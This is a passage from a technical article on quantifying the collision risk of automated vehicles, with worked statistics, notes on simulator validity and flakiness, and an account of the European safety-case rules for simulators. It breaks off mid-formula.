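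**Exposure.** The car met 297 cut-ins in 63 hours, or 4.71 per hour. De Gelder and Op den Camp estimated the standard deviation of this rate from how much the count varied from hour to hour, and got 0.52 per hour. It would have been 0.27 if cut-ins had happened independently at a constant rate, so they probably clustered, for example on the motorway part of the route.

**Distribution of the parameters.** Three numbers describe each cut-in: the gap and the speeds of the two vehicles. The shape of their joint distribution was unknown, so de Gelder and Op den Camp used *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell curve on every recorded case and averages the curves:

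f̂(x) = (1 / (N·hᵈ)) · Σ K((x − xⱼ) / h)

K is the bell curve, N the number of recorded cases, d the number of parameters and h the *bandwidth*, which sets how wide each curve is. The estimate allows values between and slightly beyond the recorded ones, and it preserves dependence between the parameters. The bandwidth is chosen by leaving out one case at a time and checking how well the others predict it. Impossible values, such as negative gaps, get a probability of zero.

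De Gelder and Op den Camp first ran 10,000 simulations using plain Monte Carlo. They then built the importance sampling distribution q around the 200 most critical runs, those with the shortest time to collision. Another 10,000 runs drawn from q gave a collision probability of 0.188% for cut-ins. The limited number of runs accounted for a standard deviation of only 0.009 percentage points.

**Limited data.** De Gelder and Op den Camp used the *bootstrap* to measure the effect of having only 297 cut-ins. This method treats the recorded cases as a stand-in for all traffic and draws new sets of 297 from them, in which some cases appear several times and others not at all. They made 1,000 such sets, fitted a new distribution to each and recalculated the collision probability. The results had a standard deviation of 0.138 percentage points.

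With importance sampling, a new distribution changes only the weights, so the same 10,000 runs were used for all 1,000 sets. Simulating each set separately would have taken ten million runs. Huang and colleagues had proposed reusing runs this way in 2019.

**Combining the errors.** The variances from limited data and limited simulation add up to the variance σₚ² of the collision probability p. With the exposure E and its variance σ_E², the variance of the risk is

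Var(risk) = E²·σₚ² + p²·σ_E² + σ_E²·σₚ²

For cut-ins, the three terms are 4.27 × 10⁻⁵, 0.09 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.05 × 10⁻⁵. The square root of their sum is 6.64 × 10⁻³ collisions per hour, compared with an estimated risk of 4.71 × 0.00188 = 8.85 × 10⁻³. The full results are:

| | Leading vehicle slows down | Cut-in | Approaching a slower vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure per hour | 20.6 | 4.71 | 4.62 |
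| Collision probability | 0.73% | 0.19% | 0.92% |
| Standard deviation from limited data | 0.15 points | 0.14 points | 0.51 points |
| Standard deviation from limited simulation | 0.013 points | 0.009 points | 0.013 points |
| Collisions per hour | 0.151 | 0.00885 | 0.0425 |
| Standard deviation of collisions per hour | 0.033 (22%) | 0.00664 (75%) | 0.024 (56%) |

The standard deviation from limited data was 11 to 38 times that from limited simulation, so more simulation runs would have barely reduced the total uncertainty. Reducing the error from 75% to 10% would take about 56 times as much driving, or some 3,500 hours, if the error shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. The error shrinks more slowly with kernel density estimation, so more than 3,500 hours would be needed.

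Exposure, or how often the car encounters a scenario, matters as much as the collision probability. A collision was more likely when the car approached a slower vehicle than when the vehicle ahead slowed down, but the second scenario occurred more than four times as often, so its risk was over three times as high.

The controller would be unacceptable on the road, since the cut-ins alone imply a collision about every 113 hours if no driver intervenes. De Gelder and Op den Camp chose it because it is easy to explain and quick to simulate. A better system would collide less often, and assessing it would take much more data. As an example of a claim the method could support, their abstract mentions being able to say "with 95% certainty" that a system causes fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The case study counted collisions, not deaths, and its estimated rate was far higher.

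### What the error bounds leave out

With a standard deviation of 75%, a range of two standard deviations either side of the estimate would extend below zero, so it can't be used as the error bounds on the risk. The true value of a small probability can be much further above the estimate than below it. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by taking percentiles from the bootstrap results.

The calculation also treats the errors in exposure and collision probability as independent. De Gelder and Op den Camp justify this by noting that both estimates are unbiased, but unbiased estimates from the same drives can still have correlated errors. For example, if traffic was unusually dense during the recorded hours, cut-ins and short gaps could both be overrepresented. In this study, even perfectly correlated errors would have raised the standard deviation only from 0.0066 to about 0.0075.

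Kernel density estimation introduces an error that the bootstrap does not correct. Smoothing widens the distribution, which makes the extreme cases that lead to collisions seem more likely. In the invented cut-in example, with a common rule for choosing the bandwidth, smoothing alone would raise the average estimate from 1.0% to 1.8% with fifty recordings and to 1.1% with 5,000. De Gelder and Op den Camp also found that estimated collision probabilities fell as they added data.

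A single event can also change the estimate. After about 37 hours of data, the car, driving at 27.9 m/s, approached a vehicle travelling at 11.5 m/s, and the estimated risk for that category visibly jumped.

The bootstrap also cannot produce cases unlike any in the data. If fifty recorded cut-ins include no inattentive drivers, every new data set drawn from them will contain none either, and the error bounds will be too narrow.

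TNO (2024) lists further sources of error that the calculation does not cover, such as scenarios missed in the recordings, inaccurate measurements, too few parameters, and data from conditions unlike those in which the system will operate. The calculation also omits scenario categories that nobody thought of and errors in the simulation models.

### From collisions to injuries and whole trips

TNO also adds severity to the risk formula, multiplying each simulated collision by the probability that it causes a given level of injury. In SIFAD, Werling and colleagues use a similar chain, which usually starts with the rate of the scenario and the probability that the vehicle fails in it. If the dangerous behaviour can happen at any time, they instead multiply its rate by the share of driving time spent in the scenario. For example, if a vehicle brakes for no reason once in 1,000 hours and has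 a car close behind it 10% of the time, the two would coincide once in 10,000 hours. They then multiply that rate by the probabilities of a collision and an injury.

The total collision rate for a trip is at most the sum of the rates for all scenario categories. For the cruise control, this sum is 0.20 collisions per hour. The true rate is lower if categories overlap. For example, a slow car that cuts in can count as both a cut-in and a slower vehicle ahead.

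### How much the choice of distribution matters

The 2023 calculation takes kernel density estimation as given. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) tested an alternative, the *normalizing flow*, which is a neural network that learns to transform a simple bell curve into the distribution of the data. They fitted both methods to 2,916 cut-ins on German motorways, each described by four parameters, and simulated a model of a careful driver.

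The collision probability from kernel density estimation was roughly 40 times as high as that from the normalizing flow. The flow described held-out cut-ins better overall, but for the most extreme cut-ins, which matter most for collisions, kernel density estimation did better with little data, and the two methods did about equally well with more data. De Gelder and colleagues did not have the true collision rate, so they could not say which estimate was closer to it.

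This discrepancy is much larger than the 75% standard deviation, although the two studies used different data and different systems. When de Gelder and colleagues repeated the kernel estimate fifty times on the full data set, the results hardly varied, so the spread between repeats did not reveal the disagreement. A cautious tester would fit several kinds of distribution and report the range of results. Collecting more of the extreme cases, where the methods disagree, would be better still.

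### Nested sampling and probability boxes

All the calculations so far produce a single estimate with an error. One can also keep aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separate throughout the calculation.

*Nested sampling* uses two loops. The outer loop draws a value for each quantity the tester does not know, such as the standard deviation of the gaps. The inner loop holds those values fixed, simulates many cut-ins with different gaps, and calculates a collision probability. Each pass of the outer loop therefore produces one collision probability. The spread within an inner loop is aleatory, and the spread between these probabilities is epistemic.

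The outer loop can draw pairs of mean and standard deviation that fit the fifty recorded cut-ins, as the bootstrap does. About 95% of the resulting collision probabilities would lie below 3.0%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3.0% of cut-ins end in a collision. The claim about 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour also combines a rate with a degree of confidence in that rate.

Nested sampling with 200 outer draws and 10,000 runs per draw takes two million runs. Reweighting the runs avoids most of this computation when the uncertainty affects only how often each scenario occurs. The tester has to repeat the runs if they are unsure how the simulated vehicle responds to a given scenario.

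The outer loop needs a distribution for the unknown quantities. If the tester knows only that the standard deviation lies between 4 m and 6 m, a *probability box* can represent this without one. It consists of a lower and an upper limit on the probability of falling below each value:

| Gap | Lowest share of cut-ins with a shorter gap | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 13.3 m | 0.2% | 2.6% |
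| 20 m | 10.6% | 20.2% |
| 25 m | 50% | 50% |
| 30 m | 79.8% | 89.4% |

The limits are equal at 25 m because the example treats the mean as known. The row for 13.3 m gives the familiar range for the collision probability.

Probability boxes widen quickly as unknowns accumulate. If the share of wet roads is also known only to be between 10% and 30%, the collision probability can be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.0%. The upper end combines the widest spread of gaps with the wettest roads. That pairing may be unlikely, but the tester has no probabilities to rule it out.

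### Whether to merge the two into one number

A single number is easier to use than a range. A regulator comparing a vehicle with human drivers has to decide yes or no, and a range from 0.5% to 5.0% will often contain the limit. An average, such as the 1.4% for equally likely standard deviations of 4 m and 6 m, also predicts the next cut-in well.

The average is misleading for a fleet, because every vehicle in it faces the same unknown. Over 1,000 cut-ins, the expected number of collisions is about 2 if the standard deviation is 4 m and about 26 if it is 6 m. A manufacturer who treated 1.4% as a known rate would expect about 14 collisions and put the chance of five or fewer below 1%. The real chance of five or fewer is about a half, and the chance of more than 20 is over 40%. The average therefore does not show how bad the outcome could be. Calculating it also requires weights for the unknowns,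 which the tester may have to invent.

It seems best to report both the average and the range, and to base the release decision on the upper end of the range. The average can be used for comparisons and predictions, provided its weights have some support in data.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a middle way that Zhao and colleagues recommend exploring for scenario tests. The tester states only a partial belief, and the method uses the most pessimistic distribution that fits it. Suppose a tester is 90% confident that the collision probability is at most 1%. The worst case is a 90% chance that it is exactly 1% and a 10% chance that every cut-in ends in a collision, which gives an average collision probability of 10.9%. After 100 cut-ins drawn at random from traffic without a collision, the worst-case average falls to about 1.04%. More successful runs cannot bring it below 1%, because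 the tester's stated belief allows the collision probability to be exactly 1%. To claim a lower average, the tester would have to justify a stronger belief at the start.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this approach when a vehicle moves to a new season or place. It treats the failure probabilities before and after the change as separate unknowns and states a confidence that each is below a small limit. Comparing how often each scenario occurs in the two settings can inform that confidence, so evidence from summer can be given less weight when assessing winter driving.

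## Errors in the simulation itself

The error bounds so far assume that the simulated vehicle behaves like the real one. Suppose the simulated vehicle in the cut-in brakes at 6 m/s² but the real one reaches only 5.4 m/s². The real vehicle needs a gap of 14.3 m instead of 13.3 m, so 1.6% of cut-ins end in a collision, compared with 1.0% in the simulation.

More runs do not reveal this error, just as they do not reveal errors in the input data. With 10,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.8% to 1.2%, which excludes the true value. Ten brake tests on a track would expose the error. If single tests varied by about 0.5 m/s², their average would be accurate to about 0.16 m/s², well below the simulator's error of 0.6 m/s².

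Testers often report three different errors as a single figure:

| Error | Example in the cut-in | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter between runs | One batch of 1,000 runs has 7 collisions and the next has 13 | More runs |
| Uncertainty about the inputs | Fifty recorded cut-ins give only a rough estimate of how much gaps vary | More recordings |
| Systematic error in the model | The simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones | Comparison with the real vehicle |

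### Runs that change when repeated

Some of the scatter comes from drawing a different gap for each run, but the verdict can also change when a tester runs the same concrete scenario twice. Software engineers call such a test *flaky*.

*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, distinguishes intended from unintended variation. A simulated lidar may drop weak points at random to imitate a real one, and the tester can reproduce this by fixing the random seed. Unintended variation is harder to control. Some simulators run on game engines, which carry out many tasks in parallel, in an order that can differ from run to run. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant differences between repeated tests in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator,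 even with identical starting conditions.

Osikowicz and colleagues repeated a benchmark of 220 short driving scenarios in CARLA, and the verdict changed in 43.6% of them. In a simpler simulator, MetaDrive, it changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The two experiments used different driving systems and scenarios, so the simulators may not account for the whole difference.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied five combinations of simulator and driving system. The share of tests that passed on some runs and failed on others ranged from 1% to 74%. In one example, two runs began from the same scene, but the car avoided a bicycle in one and hit it in the other. Both runs looked realistic, so discarding implausible runs would not have removed the inconsistency.

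Repeating each test and keeping the worst result revealed between 12 and 888 more failures than running each test once. This helps find faults, but it inflates risk estimates. A test that fails in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. To estimate risk, a tester should use the share of runs that failed.

The source of the variation also matters. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes an elevator system whose software uses a randomised search to decide which car to send, so repeated runs differ even in a deterministic simulator. This variation would also occur in a real building, so it belongs in the risk estimate.

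Variation that exists only in the simulator can distort the estimate, and averaging over many runs does not correct the error. Suppose a timing fault in the simulator makes the vehicle in the cut-in react after 0.3 s in half of the runs and after 0.7 s in the other half. The average reaction time is still the correct 0.5 s, but the collision probability is 0.3% in the first half and 2.7% in the second, so the estimate converges to 1.5% instead of 1.0%.

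### The reality gap

The *reality gap* is the difference between what happens in a simulated scenario and what would happen in the same scenario in reality. It causes *false confidence* if the simulation hides real failures, as the simulated brakes do in the cut-in, and *false alarms* if the simulation produces failures that would not happen in reality.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap, selected from 4,195 publications. Of the selected studies, 76% try to reduce the gap and the rest only measure it. Most concern the realism of scenarios and traffic (109 studies) or of sensor data (105), and only three examine communication links. The search covered peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it leaves out much of what manufacturers do internally.

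Nearly all the studies report some check, but few checks cover more than one part of the system. Lambertenghi and colleagues sort the main metrics into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use metrics from at least two families, and three use all four.

Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that a smaller discrepancy between simulation and reality does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests give the same verdict. A discrepancy matters only if it changes how the vehicle drives and that change alters the verdict. Each step needs its own evidence. More realistic camera images may leave the driving unchanged, while a small timing error can change the verdict when the vehicle only just stops in time. An improvement over an older simulator also does not show that the remaining discrepancy is acceptable.

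In the cut-in, the braking error does not change the result at a gap of 20 m, where both the simulated and the real vehicle avoid a collision. At 14 m, only the simulated vehicle avoids one. The results differ only at gaps between 13.3 m and 14.3 m, which make up 0.6% of cut-ins. The simulation therefore matches the real result in 99.4% of cut-ins but misses more than a third of the collisions.

An overall agreement rate can hide a large error in the collision probability. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend counting false confidence and false alarms separately, and distinguishing routine scenarios from those close to the pass/fail limit.

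### Simulated verdicts on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison between simulation and a real car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used Scenic to describe an automated car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They simulated 1,294 versions in a digital copy of a Californian test track, and the car came too close to the pedestrian in 2% of them. They then chose seven versions, some safe and some unsafe, and ran them 23 times on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

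| Verdict in simulation | Runs on the track | Runs with the same verdict on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. The "safe" case that failed was a near miss, with a minimum distance of 5.85 m in simulation and 1.94 m on the track, measured from the centre of the car. With so few runs, the true share of simulated results that hold on the track could be anywhere from about 25% to 91% for unsafe cases and from 68% to almost 100% for safe ones.

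The 93.3% is less reassuring than it looks because 98% of the versions were safe in simulation. If only 2% of those were unsafe in reality, they would outnumber the versions that were unsafe in both simulation and reality.

Fremont and colleagues also simulated each of four track runs five times, using the conditions recorded on the track. They compared the car's paths using a measure that combines errors in position, in metres, with errors in timing, in seconds. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 units on average, but from each other by only 1 to 4. A tester who judged the simulator's error by the scatter between its runs would have underestimated it in all four cases.

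Some of the difference came from the track tests, where a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Track tests are also slow. Eight people took half a day to set up, and about 25 runs took another half day.

### When two simulators disagree

Comparing two simulators is cheaper than testing on a track. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both fast and detailed simulators. The fast simulators gave the driving software the true positions of other road users and simplified the vehicle's motion, while the detailed ones modelled the vehicle's physics more fully. The verdicts from the fast and detailed simulators matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and in 62.3% for another, FrenetiX.

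Almost all the matching verdicts were passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators, and the fast simulators reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures found by the detailed ones. (Sorokin and colleagues write that missed failures outnumbered false alarms, but their published precision and recall imply the opposite.) Two simulators that produced failures at the published rates, but in unrelated scenarios, would still agree about 77% and 67% of the time. The observed agreement is therefore no evidence that the fast simulators can identify dangerous scenarios.

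SimFusion is a *multi-fidelity* method, which combines simulators that differ in detail and computing time. It first runs a set of scenarios in both a fast and a detailed simulator, then trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two verdicts will match. During a search for failures, it uses the fast simulator when the classifier predicts a match with high confidence, and the detailed one otherwise. Sorokin and colleagues also describe MFBO-Drive, a 2026 method that chooses both the scenario to run and the level of detail.

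On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer detailed runs. These counts include only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. In a cut-in scenario, SimFusion found an average of 177 failures per search, compared with 129.

Much of this gain came from mixing the simulators rather than from the classifier. When Sorokin and colleagues chose the simulator at random, SimFusion outperformed this version by only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, the random version would have found about 36 failures per search, compared with 16 for the detailed simulator alone and 44 for SimFusion.

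SimFusion also misses failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in a pedestrian scenario and 16% in a motorway scenario. A developer looking for faults can accept missing some failures, but these passes are not reliable enough for estimating risk. The detailed simulator also only approximates reality, and Sorokin and colleagues did not check its results against a real vehicle.

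### Adding the error to the model

A tester who knows that a simulator is wrong can include the error explicitly. A *discrepancy term* d represents the difference that remains even with the best possible settings:

real result = simulated result + d

*An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) describes how to estimate d and the simulator's parameters together from measurements. One option is to model d with a *Gaussian process*, a flexible curve fitted to the data, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

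The same measurements can often support several explanations. Suppose track tests at a closing speed of 10 m/s show that the vehicle needs a gap of 14.3 m, not the simulated 13.3 m. Three different corrections would fit this result exactly:

| Correction | Gap needed at 10 m/s | Gap needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Braking is 5.4 m/s², not 6 m/s² | 14.3 m | 47.0 m |
| Reaction time is 0.59 s, not 0.5 s | 14.3 m | 45.2 m |
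| A constant 0.9 m is missing (d = 0.9 m) | 14.3 m | 44.3 m |

All three corrections work at the tested speed of 10 m/s, but their results differ by almost 3 m at 20 m/s. More tests at 10 m/s would not show which one is right. The tester would have to measure at another speed, or measure reaction time and braking separately.

Developers sometimes have hardly any real measurements to learn from. For example, they train spacecraft navigation software almost entirely on simulated images because labelled images of the target in orbit barely exist. They vary the appearance of these images to prepare the software for real lighting. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) describes this variation as a discrepancy model that amounts to an unvalidated guess. It tested the approach on photographs of a physical mock-up in diffuse light and in harsh, sun-like light. The variations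 were meant to prepare the software for harsh light, but they matched neither kind of light well and came markedly closer to diffuse light. The software also gave no warning that it was failing.

### Using several simulators

An *ensemble* runs the same scenario in several simulators and uses the differences between them as a sign of model error. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) favours test cases with the same outcome in each simulator, on the grounds that these are likely to be more reliable. This can filter out faults specific to one simulator, but Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with physical tests.

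Comparing the simulators in an ensemble reveals only the errors they do not share, and simulators built from the same data or software may share many. For example, suppose three simulators of the cut-in use braking decelerations of 5.8, 6.0 and 6.2 m/s² and give collision probabilities between 0.8% and 1.1%, when the true probability is 1.6%. All three teams may have taken their braking figures from tests with new tyres.

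### Validation against physical tests

Physical tests can measure the error directly if the tester compares the right quantities. In an invented example, Zhao and colleagues count near misses in 3.4% of 500 road scenarios and 2.25% of 2,000 simulated ones. The simulator fails their check, which requires 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. After improvements, its rate is 2.9%, which would pass.

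The tester then runs 50,000 simulations and gets a near-miss rate of 2.83% with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. The standard error measures only the scatter between runs. The check allows the simulated and real rates to differ by up to two points, so the real rate could still be as high as 4.8%. If the developers had tuned the simulator to the same 500 road scenarios, passing the check would be even weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend using separate data for tuning and evaluation.

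*Sim2Val* (2025) uses simulation to make estimates based on real measurements more precise. It compares real and simulated results for the same cases, then uses the relation between them to correct a larger set of simulated results. In the cut-in, the average safety margin is 11.7 m in simulation. If margins in twenty matched track tests averaged 0.9 m less than in their simulated counterparts, the corrected average would be 10.8 m. Twenty track tests alone would leave a standard error of about 1.1 m, because gaps vary so much. The differences between matched real and simulated margins vary far less, so the corrected estimate is more precise. The method works only if the real and simulated results are correlated, and an accurate average margin does not guarantee an accurate collision probability.

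Other methods bound the error without assuming anything about how the simulator works. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) estimates how large the difference between real and simulated results is across a population of scenarios. This could support a claim that the error is below a given limit in 95% of scenarios. However, the collisions in the cut-in come from about 1% of scenarios, which could all be among the 5% that the claim doesn't cover.

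### Outside the tested conditions

All these methods depend on measurements or assumptions that hold only under certain conditions. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (Braun, Steimle and colleagues, 2024) proposes recording each model's *validity domain*, the operating conditions under which it is accurate enough for its purpose. Each model has a "contract" with an assumption about those conditions and a guarantee about its accuracy. Software can then check whether the models cover a test case and monitor whether a run leaves their validity domains.

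For example, the contract for a brake model might cover dry roads and closing speeds up to 10 m/s. A monitor would flag a cut-in with a closing speed of 20 m/s, where the three corrections in the table above give different answers. But a monitor can check only the conditions listed in the contract. If nobody listed brake temperature, the monitor would not flag a cut-in after a long descent that had overheated the brakes.

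A simulation may also be invalid even if each of its models is valid. In *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing*, Schütt, Steimle and colleagues (2021) point out that coupling simulation models creates additional problems, and they knew of no established method for validating models together with their coupling. For example, a camera model and a brake model might each be accurate, but if the simulator passes data between them too quickly, the simulated vehicle would react sooner than the real one.

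Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest reporting a verdict as unresolved if a plausible simulation error could change it. Suppose track tests on a dry road show that the vehicle's braking is between 5 and 6 m/s². The collision probability is then between 1.0% and 2.3%, and the verdict is unresolved for gaps between 13.3 m and 15 m. Further track tests are most useful at those gaps. On a wet road this braking range no longer applies, so the tester would have to measure it again.

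## What the evidence can support in a safety case

A safety case has to lead from simulated scenarios to the claim that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk by comparison. It is a level of risk, for occupants and other road users, higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Suppose the maker of the vehicle in the cut-in example has estimated the collision rate for every scenario category it knows. The estimate supports the claim only if all of these premises hold:

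- The testers have found enough of the scenario categories that the vehicle will meet.
- The frequencies and distributions are right.
- The simulation behaves like the real vehicle in real traffic.
- The system on the road is the one the testers simulated.
- The limit between acceptable and unreasonable risk is the proper one.

Each premise can fail on its own.

### Scenario categories nobody has recorded

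Nobody can list every situation that traffic will produce, and a scenario category missing from the list adds nothing to the estimated risk, however dangerous it is. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) leave finding all relevant categories to future work. Statistical methods can still estimate how much a list is missing.

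The *coupon-collector problem* takes its name from people who collect a set of cards, one random card per packet. If n scenario categories are equally common, the average number of recorded scenarios needed to see all of them is

n · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

If 30 scenario categories were equally common, a team would need to record about 120 scenarios on average to see every category at least once. In traffic, some categories are much rarer than others, and the rarest determine how long the search takes. If one category makes up one scenario in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of recording it. Calculating the average also requires the total number of categories, which the team does not know.

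*Unseen-species* methods, which ecologists use to estimate how many species an expedition missed, avoid this problem. Suppose a team records 1,000 motorway scenarios and sorts them into 30 categories. Four categories appear once, two appear twice and 24 appear more often. A category that appeared once could easily have been missed, so the number of such categories indicates how much remains unseen. With f₁ categories seen once, f₂ seen twice and n scenarios in total, two standard estimates are

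chance that the next scenario is of a new category ≈ f₁ / n = 4 / 1,000 = 0.4%

number of categories missed ≈ f₁² / (2·f₂) = 16 / 4 = 4

The first estimate, Good–Turing, gives a 0.4% chance that the next scenario belongs to a category not yet seen, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. In de Gelder and Op den Camp's recordings, the three categories they studied came up about 30 times an hour in total. At that rate, the vehicle would meet a new category about once every eight hours. The second estimate is a lower bound, because many extremely rare categories could exist without appearing in the sample.

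Very rare categories can still matter. The European Commission suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for new systems. If one in a thousand encounters with an unknown category killed someone, that category alone would reach the limit by occurring once every 10,000 hours. The team would need about 30,000 hours of recordings for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The estimates also depend on how the team sorts its scenarios. If it merged the four categories seen once into a single category called "other", the estimated chance of meeting something new would fall from 0.4% to zero without any new data, because no category would have appeared exactly once.

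A more basic limitation is that these methods assume future scenarios come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. For example, recordings made before a city had electric scooters for hire contain no sightings of them, and drivers can't cut in to watch an automated vehicle brake until there are automated vehicles on the road. The methods estimate what the team missed in the traffic it recorded, but no amount of past data sets a limit on how quickly traffic can change.

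The best reply is to keep checking whether the scenario categories are complete. On the figures above, another 1,000 scenarios should contain at most about four new categories. If the team finds ten, either traffic has changed or the first sample was too uniform, for instance because it came from one route. Narrowing the ODD also reduces the kinds of scenario that can occur.

Sharing data also helps. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe two European projects, SUNRISE and SYNERGIES, that let a tester search many scenario databases from one place. Comparing databases gives another estimate of how many scenario categories are missing. Suppose one database contains 30 categories, another contains 28, and 24 appear in both. The first contains 24 of the second's 28, or 86%. If it also contains 86% of all categories, there are about 35 in total, one more than the 34 that the two databases contain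 between them. This estimate is probably too low, since categories that are rare in one country are often rare in others.

### What generated edge cases add

Testers can also invent scenarios. European rules recommend both deriving scenarios from data and having experts look for hazards. Under these rules, parameter values for critical scenarios should not be limited to those already in databases.

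Hodge and colleagues automate part of the experts' work with language models that run on a laptop. One model takes the system's requirements and descriptions of the system and its environment, and proposes a scenario. A second model critiques the proposal, and the first refines it. The scenario then runs in a simulator, and the results determine whether the next proposal is a variation on a dangerous case or something new. Grouping the results helps find the conditions that trigger failures. Every scenario can be traced to a requirement, which is useful in a safety case.

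A generated scenario can show that the scenario list was incomplete, and the manufacturer can then fix the fault it exposes. It cannot enter the risk estimate until someone finds out how often it occurs. Unseen-species methods do not apply to generated scenarios, because the model is not sampling from traffic. If a thousand proposals contain nothing new, that may only reflect the limits of what the model can generate. A second model used as a critic may miss the same scenarios, especially if both models were trained on similar text.

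### Frequencies from too little data

The main objection to the frequency premise is that data is scarcest for the rare cases that cause collisions. This is how two ways of fitting a distribution could give collision probabilities that differ by a factor of about 40. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest a rule of thumb that describing cases that occur once in H hours requires roughly H hours of data. They add that their own recordings, from one route in daytime and good weather, represent only an operational design domain with the same conditions.

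European rules require manufacturers to support their assumptions with evidence, such as data collection, accident analysis and studies of real driving. Deployment then provides much more evidence. The 63 hours of recordings contained 297 cut-ins, and at that rate a fleet of 100 vehicles driving ten hours a day would meet about 4,700 on its first day. The assumptions therefore have the least support at release, when the manufacturer has to rely on the upper end of its error bounds.

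### European rules for simulators

A system can pass a test in simulation and fail it in reality, so European law requires the manufacturer to document how wrong its simulator could be. Part 4 of Annex III to the 2022 regulation covers the *virtual toolchain*, which is all the simulation tools a manufacturer uses to validate its system. The manufacturer has to describe the tools and their assumptions, check the code and the numerical errors, and identify the parameters that affect the results most. It then compares simulated measurements with real ones, using thresholds set in advance.

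The rules on uncertainty distinguish three places where it can enter:

- **Input data.** The manufacturer must estimate critical inputs by robust methods, such as repeated measurement.
- **Model parameters.** Critical parameters that it cannot pin down need a distribution, a confidence interval or both.
- **Model structure.** It must put numbers on the effect of its modelling assumptions, for example by comparing different kinds of model.

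The manufacturer then carries all three through the toolchain to find the uncertainty in the results, and adds safety margins if necessary. It must also "aim to distinguish" aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. Models with random elements must have a stated variance and allow exact reruns.

In the earlier cut-in example, if track tests establish only that the braking deceleration is between 5 and 6 m/s², a manufacturer allowing a sensible margin would claim a collision probability no lower than 2.3%.

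The regulation does not specify how accurate a simulator must be or how large the margins should be. The manufacturer proposes and justifies the tolerance, and the approval authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests. This flexibility makes sense for rules that cover every kind of simulator, but two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but left the toolchain rules unchanged.

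### Updates after the tests

Manufacturers change their software after release, and a safety case built on one version may not hold for the next. An overall figure can hide the difference. Suppose an update to the vehicle in the cut-in example shortens its reaction time from 0.5 s to 0.4 s for most cut-ins but lengthens it to 1.0 s for motorcycles, which make up 5% of them:

0.95 × 0.6% + 0.05 × 9.1% ≈ 1.0%

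The collision probability is the same as before the update, but it has risen from 1.0% to 9.1% for cut-ins by motorcycles.

Manufacturers can respond to software and hardware changes by tracking versions and repeating the tests. European rules give approved software an identification number and require the vehicle to store the software version with each safety-related event it records. Manufacturers must also report changes to sensors or how they are mounted. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, want manufacturers to show that an update that improves one property does not make another unacceptably worse. They also point out that a neural network can behave differently on the vehicle's own computer, where developers may have reduced its numerical precision or removed parts of it to save computing power. Rerunning archived scenarios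 on the final hardware addresses both concerns, but only for those scenarios.

### Comparing the vehicle with a careful driver

The limit can be an absolute rate, such as 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or a comparison. Under a *positive risk balance*, the automated vehicle must cause fewer injuries and deaths than a modern vehicle with a human driver. According to UN News, the new UN rules require automated vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. This is stricter than a comparison with average driving, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. "Competent" still needs a definition. Op den Camp and de Gelder note that one attempt to quantify it, based on expert assessors' ratings of drivers, has so far covered only following distances on motorways.

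A 2021 UN regulation on automated lane keeping uses a different test: the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". De Gelder and Op den Camp quantified "reasonably foreseeable" and "preventable" using the 63 hours of recordings they used for their risk estimate.

A scenario is *reasonably foreseeable* if its parameters lie within a range that traffic rarely leaves. The range has to satisfy

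exposure × (share of scenarios outside the range) = ε

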